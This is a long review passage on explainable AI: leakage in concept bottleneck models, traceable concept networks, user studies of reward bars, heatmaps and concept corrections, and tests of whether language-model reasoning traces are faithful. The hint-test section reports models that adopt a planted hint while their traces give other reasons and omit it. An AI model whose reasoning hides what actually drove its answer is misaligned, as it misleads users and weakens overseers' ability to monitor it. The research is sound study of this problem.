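In a concept bottleneck model, the answer depends on the concept scores, so the problem of choosing a method largely disappears. However, the scores themselves may be misleading. A user will naturally read a score of 0.73 for "striped chest" as fairly strong evidence of stripes, but if there is leakage, the score also contains information about the species that has nothing to do with stripes.

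Suppose some Le Conte's sparrows also have striped chests. The first part of the network, g, gives these birds a score of about 0.73 and striped Savannah sparrows a score of about 0.95. The second part, f, can then learn to multiply the score by 20, subtract 17 and output "Savannah" when the result is positive. The Le Conte's sparrow gets −2.4 and the Savannah sparrow gets 2, so both labels are right. But the user sees "striped chest: detected" for both birds, with two different species labels. If the user confirms the stripes by setting the score to 1, the result is 3 for either bird, and the network now mislabels the Le Conte's sparrow as a Savannah sparrow.

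The formal definition uses mutual information, written I(A;B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. If Cᵢ is the true value of a concept, Ĉᵢ the network's version of it and Y the right answer, there is task leakage when

I(Ĉᵢ;Y) > I(Cᵢ;Y)

The network's score for a concept contains more information about the answer than the true concept would. Leakage between concepts has the same form, with another concept Cⱼ in place of the answer Y. For instance, a score for "striped chest" might also contain information about the bird's throat.

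These quantities are hard to compute exactly, so researchers also use indirect tests. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes two. One scrambles the concepts so that their names no longer mean anything, then measures the model's accuracy. With ten possible answers, a model that relies on the concepts' meaning should fall to 10%, and anything higher indicates leakage. The other replaces the model's own concept predictions with the true values. This should raise accuracy, so a drop suggests that the model was relying on something else. A common type of model that gets its concepts without human labels leaked strongly, because its final stage picked up information about the answer from the continuous concept scores.

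One remedy is to train f independently, using only yes-or-no labels, so that it cannot learn to use extra information encoded in the decimals. This reduces accuracy when the list of concepts leaves out something important.

### Should leakage be eliminated?

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that restricting a model to its listed concepts usually reduces its accuracy too much. Real lists nearly always have gaps. For example, a model restricted to a list that lacks a concept for scales will make many mistakes when recognising reptiles.

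The position paper lists three concerns about leakage. The first is that corrections may have unpredictable effects, as in the sparrow example. The second is that a user who inspects the concepts can no longer reconstruct how the model reached its answer. The third is that the hidden information may include spurious patterns, which could make the model unfair or unreliable on new data. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts the third concern as legitimate but regards it as a problem of neural networks in general, and concentrates on defending leakage against the other two.

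Leakage, the information a model uses beyond its listed concepts, can be harmful or benign. It is benign if it meets two conditions, sufficiency and localisation. Sufficiency means that the extra information covers what the listed concepts miss about the answer. Localisation means that the information about each concept stays in the component that a user changes during an intervention, separate from the extra information. To encourage both, developers add a training penalty for wrong answers given after every listed concept has been set to its true value.

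Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on photographs of 200 bird species with just 22 concepts. One model could use only the concepts, and the other could also use 500 unnamed numbers.

| | Concepts only | Concepts plus 500 unnamed numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct species | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Concept detection (ROC-AUC, where 100% is perfect) | 93.9% | 93.7% |

The leaky model also improved more when it received correct concept values. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the largest weights in each model. On average, the leaky and strict models had 4.31 of the five in common, while two copies of the strict model trained from different random starting points had 4.45 in common. Without the extra training penalty, the leaky model had 2.01 in common with the strict one. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that, by the field's usual measures, a well-trained leaky model is about as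 interpretable as a strict one.

The results are good evidence that such a model is useful, but weaker evidence that its displayed concepts faithfully explain its answers. Most of the additional 26 percentage points of accuracy must come from information outside the 22 concepts, which users don't see if they are shown only the concepts. Comparing the five largest weights also doesn't show how much the hundreds of smaller ones add up to.

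Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its predictions when the concept list is incomplete. The 22 concepts can't determine which of 200 species a bird is, and the strict model is often wrong. But its output depends only on the values of those concepts, so they fully explain its predictions, including the wrong ones.

#### Correcting only some concepts

The defence of corrections needed revision within months. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), including Espinosa Zarlenga, proved that the two conditions do not guarantee safe corrections. They constructed examples in which localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes, yet correcting a concept increases the error by any chosen amount. This can happen because f can learn to rely on a particular combination of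 concept scores and unnamed numbers, including the usual mistakes in the scores. A correction changes the score but not the unnamed numbers, so f receives a combination that may not have appeared in training.

The original penalty only accounts for the case where every concept is correct, but real users would fix just a few. The team trained models on the bird photographs with 50 concepts at a time and simulated corrections in 512 random orders. Even with the original penalty, the average error was higher at some point in 91.2% of these sequences than before any correction. The increases were mostly small, and fixing all 50 concepts helped on average.

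Their remedy adds a second penalty during training whenever correcting one more concept makes the answer worse. This reduced the average size of the worst increase by about 93%, and accuracy fell only from 78.2% to 78.1%. The share of sequences containing a harmful step also fell, but it was still 51.4%. A display that invites users to correct concepts probably needs this kind of training.

### Tracing concepts through the whole network

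In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) tried to build a network whose concepts account for the entire score and can be traced back to the picture. A component called a sparse autoencoder learns the concepts, so nobody has to choose them beforehand. It rewrites the network's internal numbers as a combination of a few concepts from a large set. The rest of the network uses only this rewritten version, so anything the concepts fail to capture cannot affect the score. This leaves no residual like the 46% in Zhou and colleagues' topiary garden example.

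The other ingredient is a special type of layer, called B-cos. For any given picture, a stack of these layers is equivalent to a single weighted sum. This gives two exact equations:

score for an answer = sum of the concepts' contributions

activation of a concept = sum of the pixels' contributions

In one example, the concept for the colour yellow contributes 4.3% of the score for "school bus". A user could see that percentage together with the pixels that activated the concept.

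SHAP's bars add up too, so adding up isn't enough to show that an explanation matches what the network computed. FaCT has a stronger claim to faithfulness because the network computes its answer from the displayed concepts. But each concept is a learned pattern that a person names after looking at examples, so the name "yellow" can be wrong even when the percentage is right. The weights in the sum also change with the picture, so removing the yellow would not necessarily lower the score by 4.3%. Developers have to build the network this way from the start, so FaCT can't explain a model that a hospital or bank already runs. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues report that their models remain competitive at classifying ordinary photographs and that users found the concepts easier to interpret than those of earlier methods.

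### Planting a hint in the question

No comparable equation links a language model's reasoning trace to its answer, so researchers test traces by experiment. They add a hint to a question, such as a note that a user who is usually right believes the answer is B. If the model's answer changes to B, they search the trace for any mention of the hint. If the trace gives only other reasons for B, it has left out something that affected the answer.

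Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* used this design and counted only the cases in which the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) ran a larger experiment, with 9,154 trials on 11 models current in December 2025. The questions were multiple-choice, and every hint pointed to a wrong answer. With ordinary instructions to think step by step, the traces mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no clear difference (21.8%). Among models with several hundred trials each, the rate ranged from 2.0% for GPT-5.2 to 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

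The 20.7% includes trials in which the model ignored the hint. One question asked what GDP stands for, and a tag marked "General Development Plan" as the verified answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained that GDP means gross domestic product and didn't mention the tag. Mehta counts this as an unreported hint, although the tag apparently had no effect on the answer and the trace may have been faithful.

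In the more worrying trials, the model chose the hinted answer and didn't mention the hint. By Mehta's totals, this happened in 382 (10%) of the 3,819 trials without an explicit instruction to report hints. Some were probably ordinary mistakes, since models also often chose wrong answers that no hint had suggested.

After each answer, Mehta asked the model whether it had noticed any hints, and in 99.4% of the ordinary trials it said that it had. This is weaker evidence of deliberate omission than Mehta takes it to be. The question was leading, as Mehta admits, and the hint was still in the conversation, so the model could have found it when asked, even if the hint had played no part in its original answer.

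#### What forced reporting cost

Mehta also tried instructing the models to look for hints, report any they found and say whether they would follow them. In a separate test, this instruction had large side effects.

| | Ordinary instructions | Told to report hints |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the hint | 51.4% | 86.4% |
| Correct answers | 43.6% | 27.7% |
| Chose the hinted wrong answer | 29.5% | 53.2% |

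Drawing attention to the hints may have made the models more likely to follow them. But Mehta did not match the questions across conditions, so harder questions could explain part of the drop in accuracy.

When the questions contained no hint, models given this instruction still reported a hint in 150 of 220 trials (68.2%). This figure may be too high, because a program identified reports by searching for words such as "hint", "tag" and "notice", and nobody checked the results by hand. The program would count "I notice no hints in this question" as reporting a hint. Even so, the experiment gives little reason to think that an instruction alone can make traces faithful.

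*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the hint test as a measure of faithfulness, arguing that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The objection has some merit, because any readable trace has to leave out most of the computation, and an account can be incomplete without being false. It is weaker when the omitted factor decided the answer, since a user who reads an argument for B would want to know that the model chose B because someone else had suggested it.

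The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so users may also have less reasoning to read in future.

### When an unfaithful step is still useful

A user may not care how the model reached its answer as long as the steps let them check it. Mehta illustrates the hint test with the sum 15 + 27 and a hidden tag that gives the answer as 40. The model writes "15 + 27 = 40" and doesn't mention the tag. This trace is unfaithful, but anyone who can add will reject it. Similarly, if every line of a mathematical proof follows from the lines before it, the theorem is true even if the model guessed the result and wrote the proof afterwards.

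This works because the displayed steps establish the answer on their own. It also requires a reader who can spot a bad step, which many people find difficult.

A recruiter, by contrast, can't verify a hiring score by checking the displayed reasons. Suppose a model gives an applicant 58 out of 100 and displays two reasons: two years of experience and no management role. The CV confirms both, but they don't establish that 58 is the correct score. The model may have taken off 15 points because the applicant attended a women's college, and checking the displayed reasons would not reveal that. The recruiter needs a faithful explanation, one that shows what actually determined the score.

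The output doesn't reveal the bias either. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction for the same person, and in 76.8% of pairs the two models did not share the same three most important features. If sex were in the top three for only one model, a fairness audit would flag that model and pass the other, although both gave the person the same result. An unfaithful explanation could easily lead the audit to flag the wrong model.

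A recruiter who suspects that the women's college affected the score would do better to change only the college on the application and run the model again. If the score rises to 73, the college mattered, even if the displayed reasons don't include it.

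## Do people understand a model better when they see the parts?

People often understand a model better when the displayed parts directly answer the question they need to answer, such as which reward most influences a game-playing agent. Similar displays have helped much less with predicting what the model will do next. Most of the experiments behind these findings were done between 2018 and 2023 on small models. They are still relevant because they test how people read a display, which has probably changed less than the models have.

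Researchers usually measure how well people understand a model by having them predict its output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions of this test. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and its explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, its output and the explanation, then predicts the output for a changed input. A loan applicant does this when she works out whether the bank's model would still reject her if she had no late payments. In other experiments, people rank an agent's goals or identify the attributes that a classifier uses.

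### Reward bars and heatmaps in a strategy game

In 2019, Anderson and colleagues used their strategy game to test 124 people with no AI training. Everyone saw the map, the agent's action and the score, and the control group saw nothing else. A second group also saw saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the objects that most affected the agent's estimates. A third group saw reward bars, which show how much of each kind of reward the agent expects from each possible attack. A fourth group saw both displays.

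At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted what the agent would attack, then saw its choice and their group's explanation. At the end, they wrote down how they thought the agent made decisions. The researchers scored these descriptions against a rubric, giving 25% for each of four basic ideas, such as the agent's aim of maximising its score, with small bonuses for finer points and small deductions for errors. Changing the size of the bonuses and deductions barely affected the comparison between groups.

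The group with both displays scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear in about one experiment in 200 if the displays made no difference). Neither display alone produced a significant improvement over the control group. People who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, scored significantly higher than those who did not (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps gave weaker evidence of a benefit (p = 0.086), which did not meet the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

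People also learned different things from the two displays. The participants who saw reward bars, about half of the total, wrote 36 of the 46 descriptions that mentioned maximising the score and all eight that mentioned the agent's mistaken forecasts of harm to friendly forts. People who saw saliency maps wrote 10 of the 15 descriptions that mentioned how the agent's behaviour changed when its health was nearly gone.

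But no group got better at predicting the agent's choices over the 14 decisions. At one decision, 77% of participants guessed wrong, typically expecting the agent to attack an enemy tank because it was weak or threatened an ally. At another, everyone who had seen only reward bars was wrong. The choice depended on the agent's own health, which was easier to see in the saliency maps. At three decisions, the group with both displays did worst and the control group did best. Some people with both displays tried to use everything they had seen, while a control participant got one of these decisions right with the simple rule that the agent attacks the enemy with the lowest health.

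So a person can describe an agent's goals well and still not know what it will do next. Fourteen decisions may also have been too few for anyone to learn to predict this agent.

### Which rewards matter most to an agent?

Reward bars worked better when participants were asked about an agent's goals. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained several agents to drive on a simulated highway and several others to play Pacman. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping to the right-hand lane. Without seeing these values, participants said which reward in each pair the agent prioritized, or that it was indifferent.

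The researchers analysed answers from 127 people for the highway and 159 for Pacman. Some saw still images with reward bars, and others saw short videos without bars. The moments shown were either a random sample of the agent's behaviour or a policy summary, which selects moments when the choice of action made a big difference.

Reward bars significantly improved people's answers in both settings. The policy summary helped only in Pacman, and it did not significantly improve overall results for people who already had the bars. The summary may have helped them when two rewards were close in value. For the agent with 8 points for speed and 5 for lane changes, participants with bars and the summary compared the agent's preferences correctly 55% of the time, against 44% for participants with bars and random moments, though the confidence intervals overlap widely. Participants without bars were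 correct only 18% or 26% of the time.

Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task suited the bars very well. If the bar for lane changes is usually the tallest, a participant can read off the answer. The result is still useful to someone who wants to check whether a route planner puts speed ahead of safety, but it doesn't show that they could predict the planner's choice at a particular junction.

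In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) found a second explanation that did add something. Their videos showed what the agent did alongside what would have happened if it had taken its second-best action. They assigned 115 people to four groups.

| Display | Correct judgements of the agent's preferences | Average satisfaction (out of 7) |
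|---|---|---|
| Policy summary only | 31% | 5.40 |
| Videos of the alternative action | 42% | 4.90 |
| Reward bars | 45% | 5.06 |
| Reward bars and videos | 64% | 5.29 |

The combination of bars and videos was significantly better than each of the other displays. In a second experiment, 49 people tried all three explanations, and the combination again did best, with 63% correct against 48% for bars and 40% for videos. The videos may not explain all of the improvement over bars alone, because the combined display had bars for both the chosen and the rejected action, while the bars-only display had them just for the chosen one. People with the combination could therefore also compare two sets of bars.

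Participants did not seem to notice how much the combination helped them. In the second experiment, 26 of the 49 ranked the combination last, and one called it too confusing. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between groups, and the least accurate group gave the highest ratings. Septon and colleagues had also found little difference in confidence or satisfaction. A developer who chooses a display by asking users which one they like could easily reject the one they learn the most from.

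### Finding the attributes a classifier uses

Outperforming an answer-only display is a fairly weak test of an explanation, because users could also learn about a model by comparing many of its answers. *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations help users more than such comparisons do.

The researchers generated pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks. A Peeky has one pair of legs moved inwards, and a Stretchy has them moved outwards. When the leg position was ambiguous, Stretchies were more likely to be red and Peekies blue, so a network trained on the pictures learned to use colour as well as leg position. It also learned to use block shape. The researchers could change one attribute at a time and rerun the network, so they knew how much each one mattered. Moving the legs changed the network's answer in 41.7%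 of cases, changing the colour in 7.1% and changing the block shape in 3.9%. Changing the background colour or posture sometimes changed the answer too, but in no consistent direction. Participants then judged whether each of these five attributes was relevant to the network.

One group saw a grid of 50 pictures in five columns, sorted by the network's score from very certain Peeky to very certain Stretchy. This baseline is hard to beat because any attribute with a consistent influence on the network should change from one side of the grid to the other. The user also sees the network's actual behaviour, without an extra calculation that could misrepresent it, and the grid takes a developer almost no effort to make. However, in a preliminary experiment with the grid alone, only 49% of participants recognised that colour mattered.

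A second group saw counterfactual pictures, in which an animal gradually changed until the network gave a different answer. A third group saw concepts that an algorithm had extracted from the network's internal numbers. Each concept was unnamed and appeared as five pictures with highlighted regions. The researchers analysed responses from 192 of the 240 people in the main experiment.

| Display | Correct on all five attributes, on average | Legs | Colour | Background |
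|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of pictures and scores | 80.8% | 85.9% | 59.2% | 95.8% |
| Counterfactual pictures | 84.5% | 100% | 82.3% | 79.0% |
| Extracted concepts | 32.2% | 45.8% | 32.2% | 18.6% |

People who saw the concepts did much worse than people who saw the grid, and worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Many expected a relevant attribute to be highlighted completely and consistently, but the highlighting often covered the whole animal, which could have meant that its colour, shape or posture mattered. The concepts also correlated only weakly with the network's score (0.21 to 0.34).

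This is strong evidence against showing users unnamed concepts as highlighted regions, at least for attributes that occupy the same part of a picture. The case against named concepts, such as the striped chest in the sparrow display, is much weaker because they leave the user less to guess.

Counterfactual pictures did not differ significantly from the grid overall. They made legs and colour easier to identify, but they also altered the background very slightly, and some participants took this to mean that the background mattered.

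Some participants made mistakes because of their assumptions about how a model works. They saw blue animals of both kinds and concluded that colour could not be relevant. Most people who reasoned this way missed the colour bias, whichever display they saw. For any display to be much use, a tutorial might first need to explain that a network can rely on a tendency with many exceptions.

### How faithful does a heatmap need to be?

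People may not benefit from every improvement in a heatmap's faithfulness. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested this with 200 people and a simulated AI that sorted line graphs into two classes. The graphs had no real-world meaning, so participants could not rely on prior knowledge. A highlighted stretch of each graph was meant to show which part determined the AI's classification. Depending on the group, it overlapped the true region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the AI's answers for another 20 without feedback.

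Participants predicted less accurately at 70% and 55% overlap with the correct highlighting than at 100%. Accuracy did not drop further from 70% to 55%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Lower overlap mainly reduced the number of people who predicted well, instead of making everyone slightly worse. Even with perfectly correct highlighting, only some participants did much better than chance. Some people predicted well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI used. The reverse happened in the strategy game, so a single test of understanding can miss a good deal.

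Every group in this study saw a heatmap, so the study can't show whether heatmaps are better than no explanation. It does suggest that a small gain in a faithfulness score may make no difference to users. Earlier studies with photographs suggest the same. In a 2022 study that Baer and colleagues review, Colin and colleagues found no clear link between the correctness of saliency maps and people's ability to predict the model's output. For some sets of pictures, people did worse with more correct maps. But the maps from different methods also differed in complexity, which could explain part of the result.

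For language models, researchers now run similar tests on explanations written in words. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used both people and language models as predictors. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) cites work in which a model's behaviour was much easier to predict from its self-generated reasoning than from feature contributions put into words. It also warns that a language model acting as the predictor can bypass the explanation. The predictor may work out the likely answer from the question, so its high score is poor evidence that a person would learn anything from the explanation.

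### Grouping contributions into a tree

A bar chart that scores each word in a film review separately can't show that "not" reverses the meaning of "very good". *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (2018) introduced agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), which shows how groups of features, as well as single ones, contribute to a prediction. ACD first scores each word or image region, then repeatedly adds the neighbouring features that interact most strongly to groups and scores each new group. The user sees the result as a tree. For a review containing "not very good", the tree might give "very good" a positive score and the whole phrase a negative one.

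The grouping procedure also works with other ways of scoring a group. In the loan example, it could show the applicant the joint effect of debt and late payments, which the Shapley value splits between their two bars.

*Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (2021) describes the human tests. Participants looked at a few explanations from two networks and tried to identify the more accurate network. They did significantly better with ACD than with integrated gradients and occlusion, two methods that don't use a tree. But ACD's lead over contextual decomposition, the scoring method it builds on, was not significant, so the tree itself may have added little. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, people beat chance only with ACD. *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* also reports that ACD led people to trust a network's outputs more,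 but greater trust does not show better understanding.

### Explanations that feel clear

Contribution bars are among the easiest explanations to read, but they don't necessarily help people make decisions. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications each, after eight for practice. The AI was a random forest, not a neural network. One group had no AI, and another saw the AI's prediction, confidence and general accuracy. Four more groups saw the same information plus one type of explanation: similar past applications, SHAP contributions, an if-then rule, or changes that would have altered the prediction.

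Neither contributions (p = 0.035) nor altered applications (p = 0.015) significantly improved accuracy in the planned analysis, which used a threshold of 0.01. Participants found the altered applications harder to understand than the contributions. An exploratory analysis found higher accuracy with the altered applications, but it also suggested that they sometimes confused people when the AI was right.

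Cau and Spano also measured need for cognition, a personality trait for how much someone enjoys demanding thought. They split participants into high and low groups at the median. Among people who saw explanations, the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how difficult they found the task. Both groups ranked the application as most important to their decision, then the explanation, then the AI's prediction and confidence. Need for cognition reflects a preference for thinking rather than ability, so the study doesn't rule out differences between people with more and less skill at reading charts.

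A clear explanation can also lead readers to over-interpret it, inferring things it doesn't show. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) tested 200 people on explanations of a model that predicts disease risk. One explanation was a bar chart of how important each measurement, such as body-mass index (BMI) or insulin, was to the model overall. Participants read statements about each explanation and answered "true", "false" or "cannot infer". From the bar chart, they could tell which measurement was most important, but not whether raising BMI and insulin would raise the predicted risk, because the bars didn't show the direction of each measurement's effect.

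Participants correctly judged 68% of the answerable statements about the bar chart, 85% for a plot of how the prediction changed with two measurements, 53% for counterfactuals, and 50% for the model's own equation or tree diagram. On statements that the explanation could not settle, they scored highest with counterfactuals, but still only 39%, compared with about 33% for guessing among three answers. Participants read the bar chart and the plot best, but also over-interpreted them the most.

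People who over-interpreted the bar chart were significantly more confident than those who recognised its limits. By contrast, in *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tests explanations of a bird-recognition model, participants were more confident when they were right (averaging 2.95 on a four-point scale) than when they were wrong (2.32). Confidence may be a reasonable guide to whether someone has read a display correctly, but it is a poor guide to whether they know what the display leaves out.

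Part of the gap between the two kinds of statement could come from the test. "Cannot infer" was always the right answer for one kind and never for the other, so anyone reluctant to choose it would seem to over-interpret. That reluctance doesn't easily explain why people did better with counterfactuals than with the other explanations. Unfaithful explanations can't be the cause either, because the models were logistic regressions and decision trees, and the explanations matched them exactly. Xuan and colleagues recommend stating an explanation's limits. For example, a bank could note under its chart that the bar for debt does not show how much the risk would fall if the applicant paid the debt off.

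### Why parts explain the model's rule but not its errors

A short equation captures the argument of Chen and colleagues that users need relevant knowledge of their own to spot a model's errors. Let x be the input, y the right answer, g the model and ŷ = g(x) the model's answer. An ordinary explanation E is calculated from the model and the input, without any access to the right answer. Therefore

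P(y | x, g, E) = P(y | x, g)

For someone who knows the input and exactly how the model works, an explanation doesn't change how likely any answer is to be right. Real users don't know how the model works, so they can learn about it from the explanation, but they can't learn whether its prediction is wrong. This assumes that the prediction is already the best the model can make, so users can't find a better answer in the explanation.

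Suppose a model sorts news headlines by topic and highlights the most influential word. It labels "Mayor cuts funding for basketball courts" as sport and highlights "basketball". Chen and colleagues imagine an alien who knows no human language. After a few examples, the alien learns to associate the string "basketball" with the label "sport" and can predict the model's label for the next headline that contains it. But the model also highlights "basketball" in a headline about a match, where the label is correct, so the alien can't tell from the highlighting which label is wrong. An English speaker sees that the model gave too little weight to "Mayor" and "funding", and rejects the first label.

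The argument seems too strong on one point. If the contributions for and against a loan almost cancel out, even someone who knows nothing about lending might guess that the model's answer is more likely to be wrong than a clear-cut one. But with only two possible answers, that person should still follow the model as long as its borderline answers are right more than half the time.

Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 242 people used an AI's advice to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile gave an age and an education level, and the AI highlighted the feature it had supposedly used. For 106 participants, the researchers replaced the feature names with "feature A" and "feature B", so they could not apply ordinary knowledge about income. These participants agreed with the AI 70.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for those who saw the real names.

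The researchers then looked at 70 people who believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. These people agreed with 90.7% of predictions when the AI highlighted education, and with 83.6% of the same predictions when it highlighted age. The explanation gave them something to compare with their own beliefs, which affected whether they accepted a prediction. The experiment measured only agreement, so it doesn't show that they were right to doubt the predictions they rejected.

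The distinction between a model's rule and its errors explains much of the pattern in the other studies. Reward bars helped people answer questions about the model, specifically what an agent values. ACD helped people pick the more accurate network, which is a question about errors, but they could draw on what they already knew about the material. Contributions brought no clear gain in the loan study, whose participants reported little experience of judging applications. The theory sets only an upper limit, though. The extracted concepts in Sixt and colleagues' study concerned the model's rule, and people still couldn't interpret them.

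An explanation can teach people something they didn't know. Chen and colleagues describe a model that detects fake hotel reviews and treats the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake, which seems absurd at first. The fake reviews came from paid writers describing Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay tend to name the city instead of a street or neighbourhood. A user who works this out learns about fake reviews as well as the model. For users who can't, Chen and colleagues suggest adding information about the model's errors, for example that the model is right 90% of the time when "Chicago" is an important feature.

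## Does inspecting or correcting the model's concepts improve decisions?

People who see a model's concepts make better decisions than people who get no help from AI, but only slightly better decisions, if at all, than people who see just the model's label. Letting people correct the concepts has not clearly improved their decisions further. The lack of a clear improvement is surprising because a correction can add knowledge that the model lacks, which an explanation calculated from the model cannot do.

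### One correction, worked through

Suppose a concept bottleneck model tells Savannah sparrows from Le Conte's sparrows by two concepts, each worth 1 if the model detects it and 0 if not:

score for "Savannah" = −0.5 + 2.0 × striped chest − 1.5 × warm eyebrow

The model converts a score s into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) and labels the bird a Savannah sparrow if the probability is above 0.5.

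| Striped chest | Warm eyebrow | Score | Probability of "Savannah" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Yes | No | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| No | Yes | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.0 | 0.50 |

The model detects neither feature in a photograph of a Savannah sparrow, so it gives a probability of 0.38 and the wrong label. A user sees the stripes and marks the chest as striped. This correction raises the probability to 0.82 and makes the label correct.

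A user who isn't sure about the eyebrow can also click to switch it on. She sees the probability fall from 0.82 to 0.50 and learns that the answer depends on a feature she should look at more closely.

However, the model cannot check the user's corrections. If the bird is really a Le Conte's sparrow and she has mistaken a shadow for stripes, the same click turns a correct label into a wrong one with a probability of 0.82. The model that Bogani and colleagues built also treats a click as certain. It stores each concept as a number between −1 and 1, and clicking on a concept with a value of −0.5 sets it to 1, however hesitant the user is. A second click restores the original value.

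### The perfect user of 2020

The original evidence for correcting a model's concepts came from an automated test. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained models to grade the severity of arthritis in knee x-rays, on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. To simulate a radiologist's corrections, a program replaced the model's concept values with the recorded ones, in a fixed order chosen beforehand using other x-rays, and the model recomputed the grade. Replacing two concepts reduced the root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical error, from above 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3.

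Corrections also substantially improved the accuracy of a second model, which chose among 200 bird species, though a large gain required correcting several groups of concepts. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic. Their program never misjudged a feature. They had also given every bird of a species the same concept values, based on a majority vote, so each "true" value was partly a clue to the species. They wrote that showing a benefit for a radiologist working with the model would require careful studies with people.

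Even perfect corrections did not help every model. One of the x-ray models had learned to grade accurately but had become less accurate at predicting concepts, and giving it the true concept values made its grades slightly worse. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a program strengthened the concepts that the labels marked as present in each bird photograph. Accuracy rose from 76.46% to 83.16%, but 9.92% of the answers that had been right became wrong. A user who makes a true correction and sees a right answer become wrong would have little reason to make another.

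Researchers still use the automated test. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) applied it to cancer images and measured the gain in AUC, which is 0.5 for a model that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Correcting the concepts raised AUC by 0.011 for masses, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for lung nodules. The test assumes someone already knows which concepts are wrong, but a real user has to find them first. The paper lists this assumption as a limitation.

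### Users who are unsure or mistaken

In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Barker and colleagues (2023) used real human judgements instead of a perfect user's. They asked 89 people to describe 28 properties, such as wing colour and tail shape, of two birds each. Participants selected the values they thought possible and dragged bars to show how likely each was. If the bird's back was hidden, for example, they could spread the probability over several colours. About half of the photographs were ones the models had got wrong.

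The researchers then fed these answers to the models as corrections. Some corrections fixed a wrong species prediction, while others made a right one wrong. This was partly because the models had been trained on definite labels and handled intermediate values badly. Training on uncertain labels helped, though not completely. Participants also overstated their certainty, rating unlikely features as too unlikely and likely ones as too likely. They never saw the models' predictions, so the experiment tests how useful their knowledge was to a model, not how well they made decisions with its help.

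One remedy is for the model to ask for help only when the person is likely to do better. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025) developed such a model in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*. Its training objective counts an error whenever the model or the person gets a concept wrong, and adds a cost, λ, for each question to the person. Asking therefore pays when

person's error rate + λ < model's error rate

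If the model gets a concept wrong 30% of the time and a person gets it wrong 20% of the time, asking the person is worthwhile only if λ, the penalty for asking, is below 0.10. In simulations with a very low λ, the model left everything to the person.

Another remedy is to compare a user's answers with one another. The model in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* gives little weight to an answer that doesn't fit the rest. In a simulation on bird photographs where one answer in five was wrong, it reached an AUC of 93.7%, while the other models reached at most 84.0%. But this version accounts for the user's error rate, which a hospital or bank would have to estimate for its own staff.

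### Dermatologists and blackjack players

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each decided whether ten photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless growth called a seborrhoeic keratosis. The model was right on seven of the ten. It used 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and the participants could change each one with a slider.

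In a second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Its concepts described the cards, such as the total of the player's hand. Half of the players had a model that was right about 99% of the time, and the other half had one that was right about 81%. Only 52 of the players could change the concepts.

| | Dermatology specialists | Blackjack players |
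|---|---|---|
| Could intervene | 12 | 52 |
| Intervened at least once | 7 | 23 |
| Interventions | 93 | 243 |
| Error correction | 48 | 83 |
| Exploration | 45 | 160 |
| Interventions that changed the model's answer | 14 | 29 |

The researchers counted an intervention as error correction if the player changed a concept once and moved the slider nearly all the way to "present" or "absent". They counted everything else, such as moving a slider back and forth or leaving it in the middle, as exploration. This measure of intention is rough, since a player can also explore with one decisive movement. Still, players with the accurate model, who had few errors to correct, mostly explored. Interventions on correctly detected concepts became rarer as the games went on, while interventions on wrongly detected ones stayed at about two per case. Players seem to have tried out the sliders at first and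 later used them mainly to correct errors.

#### Agreement with the model

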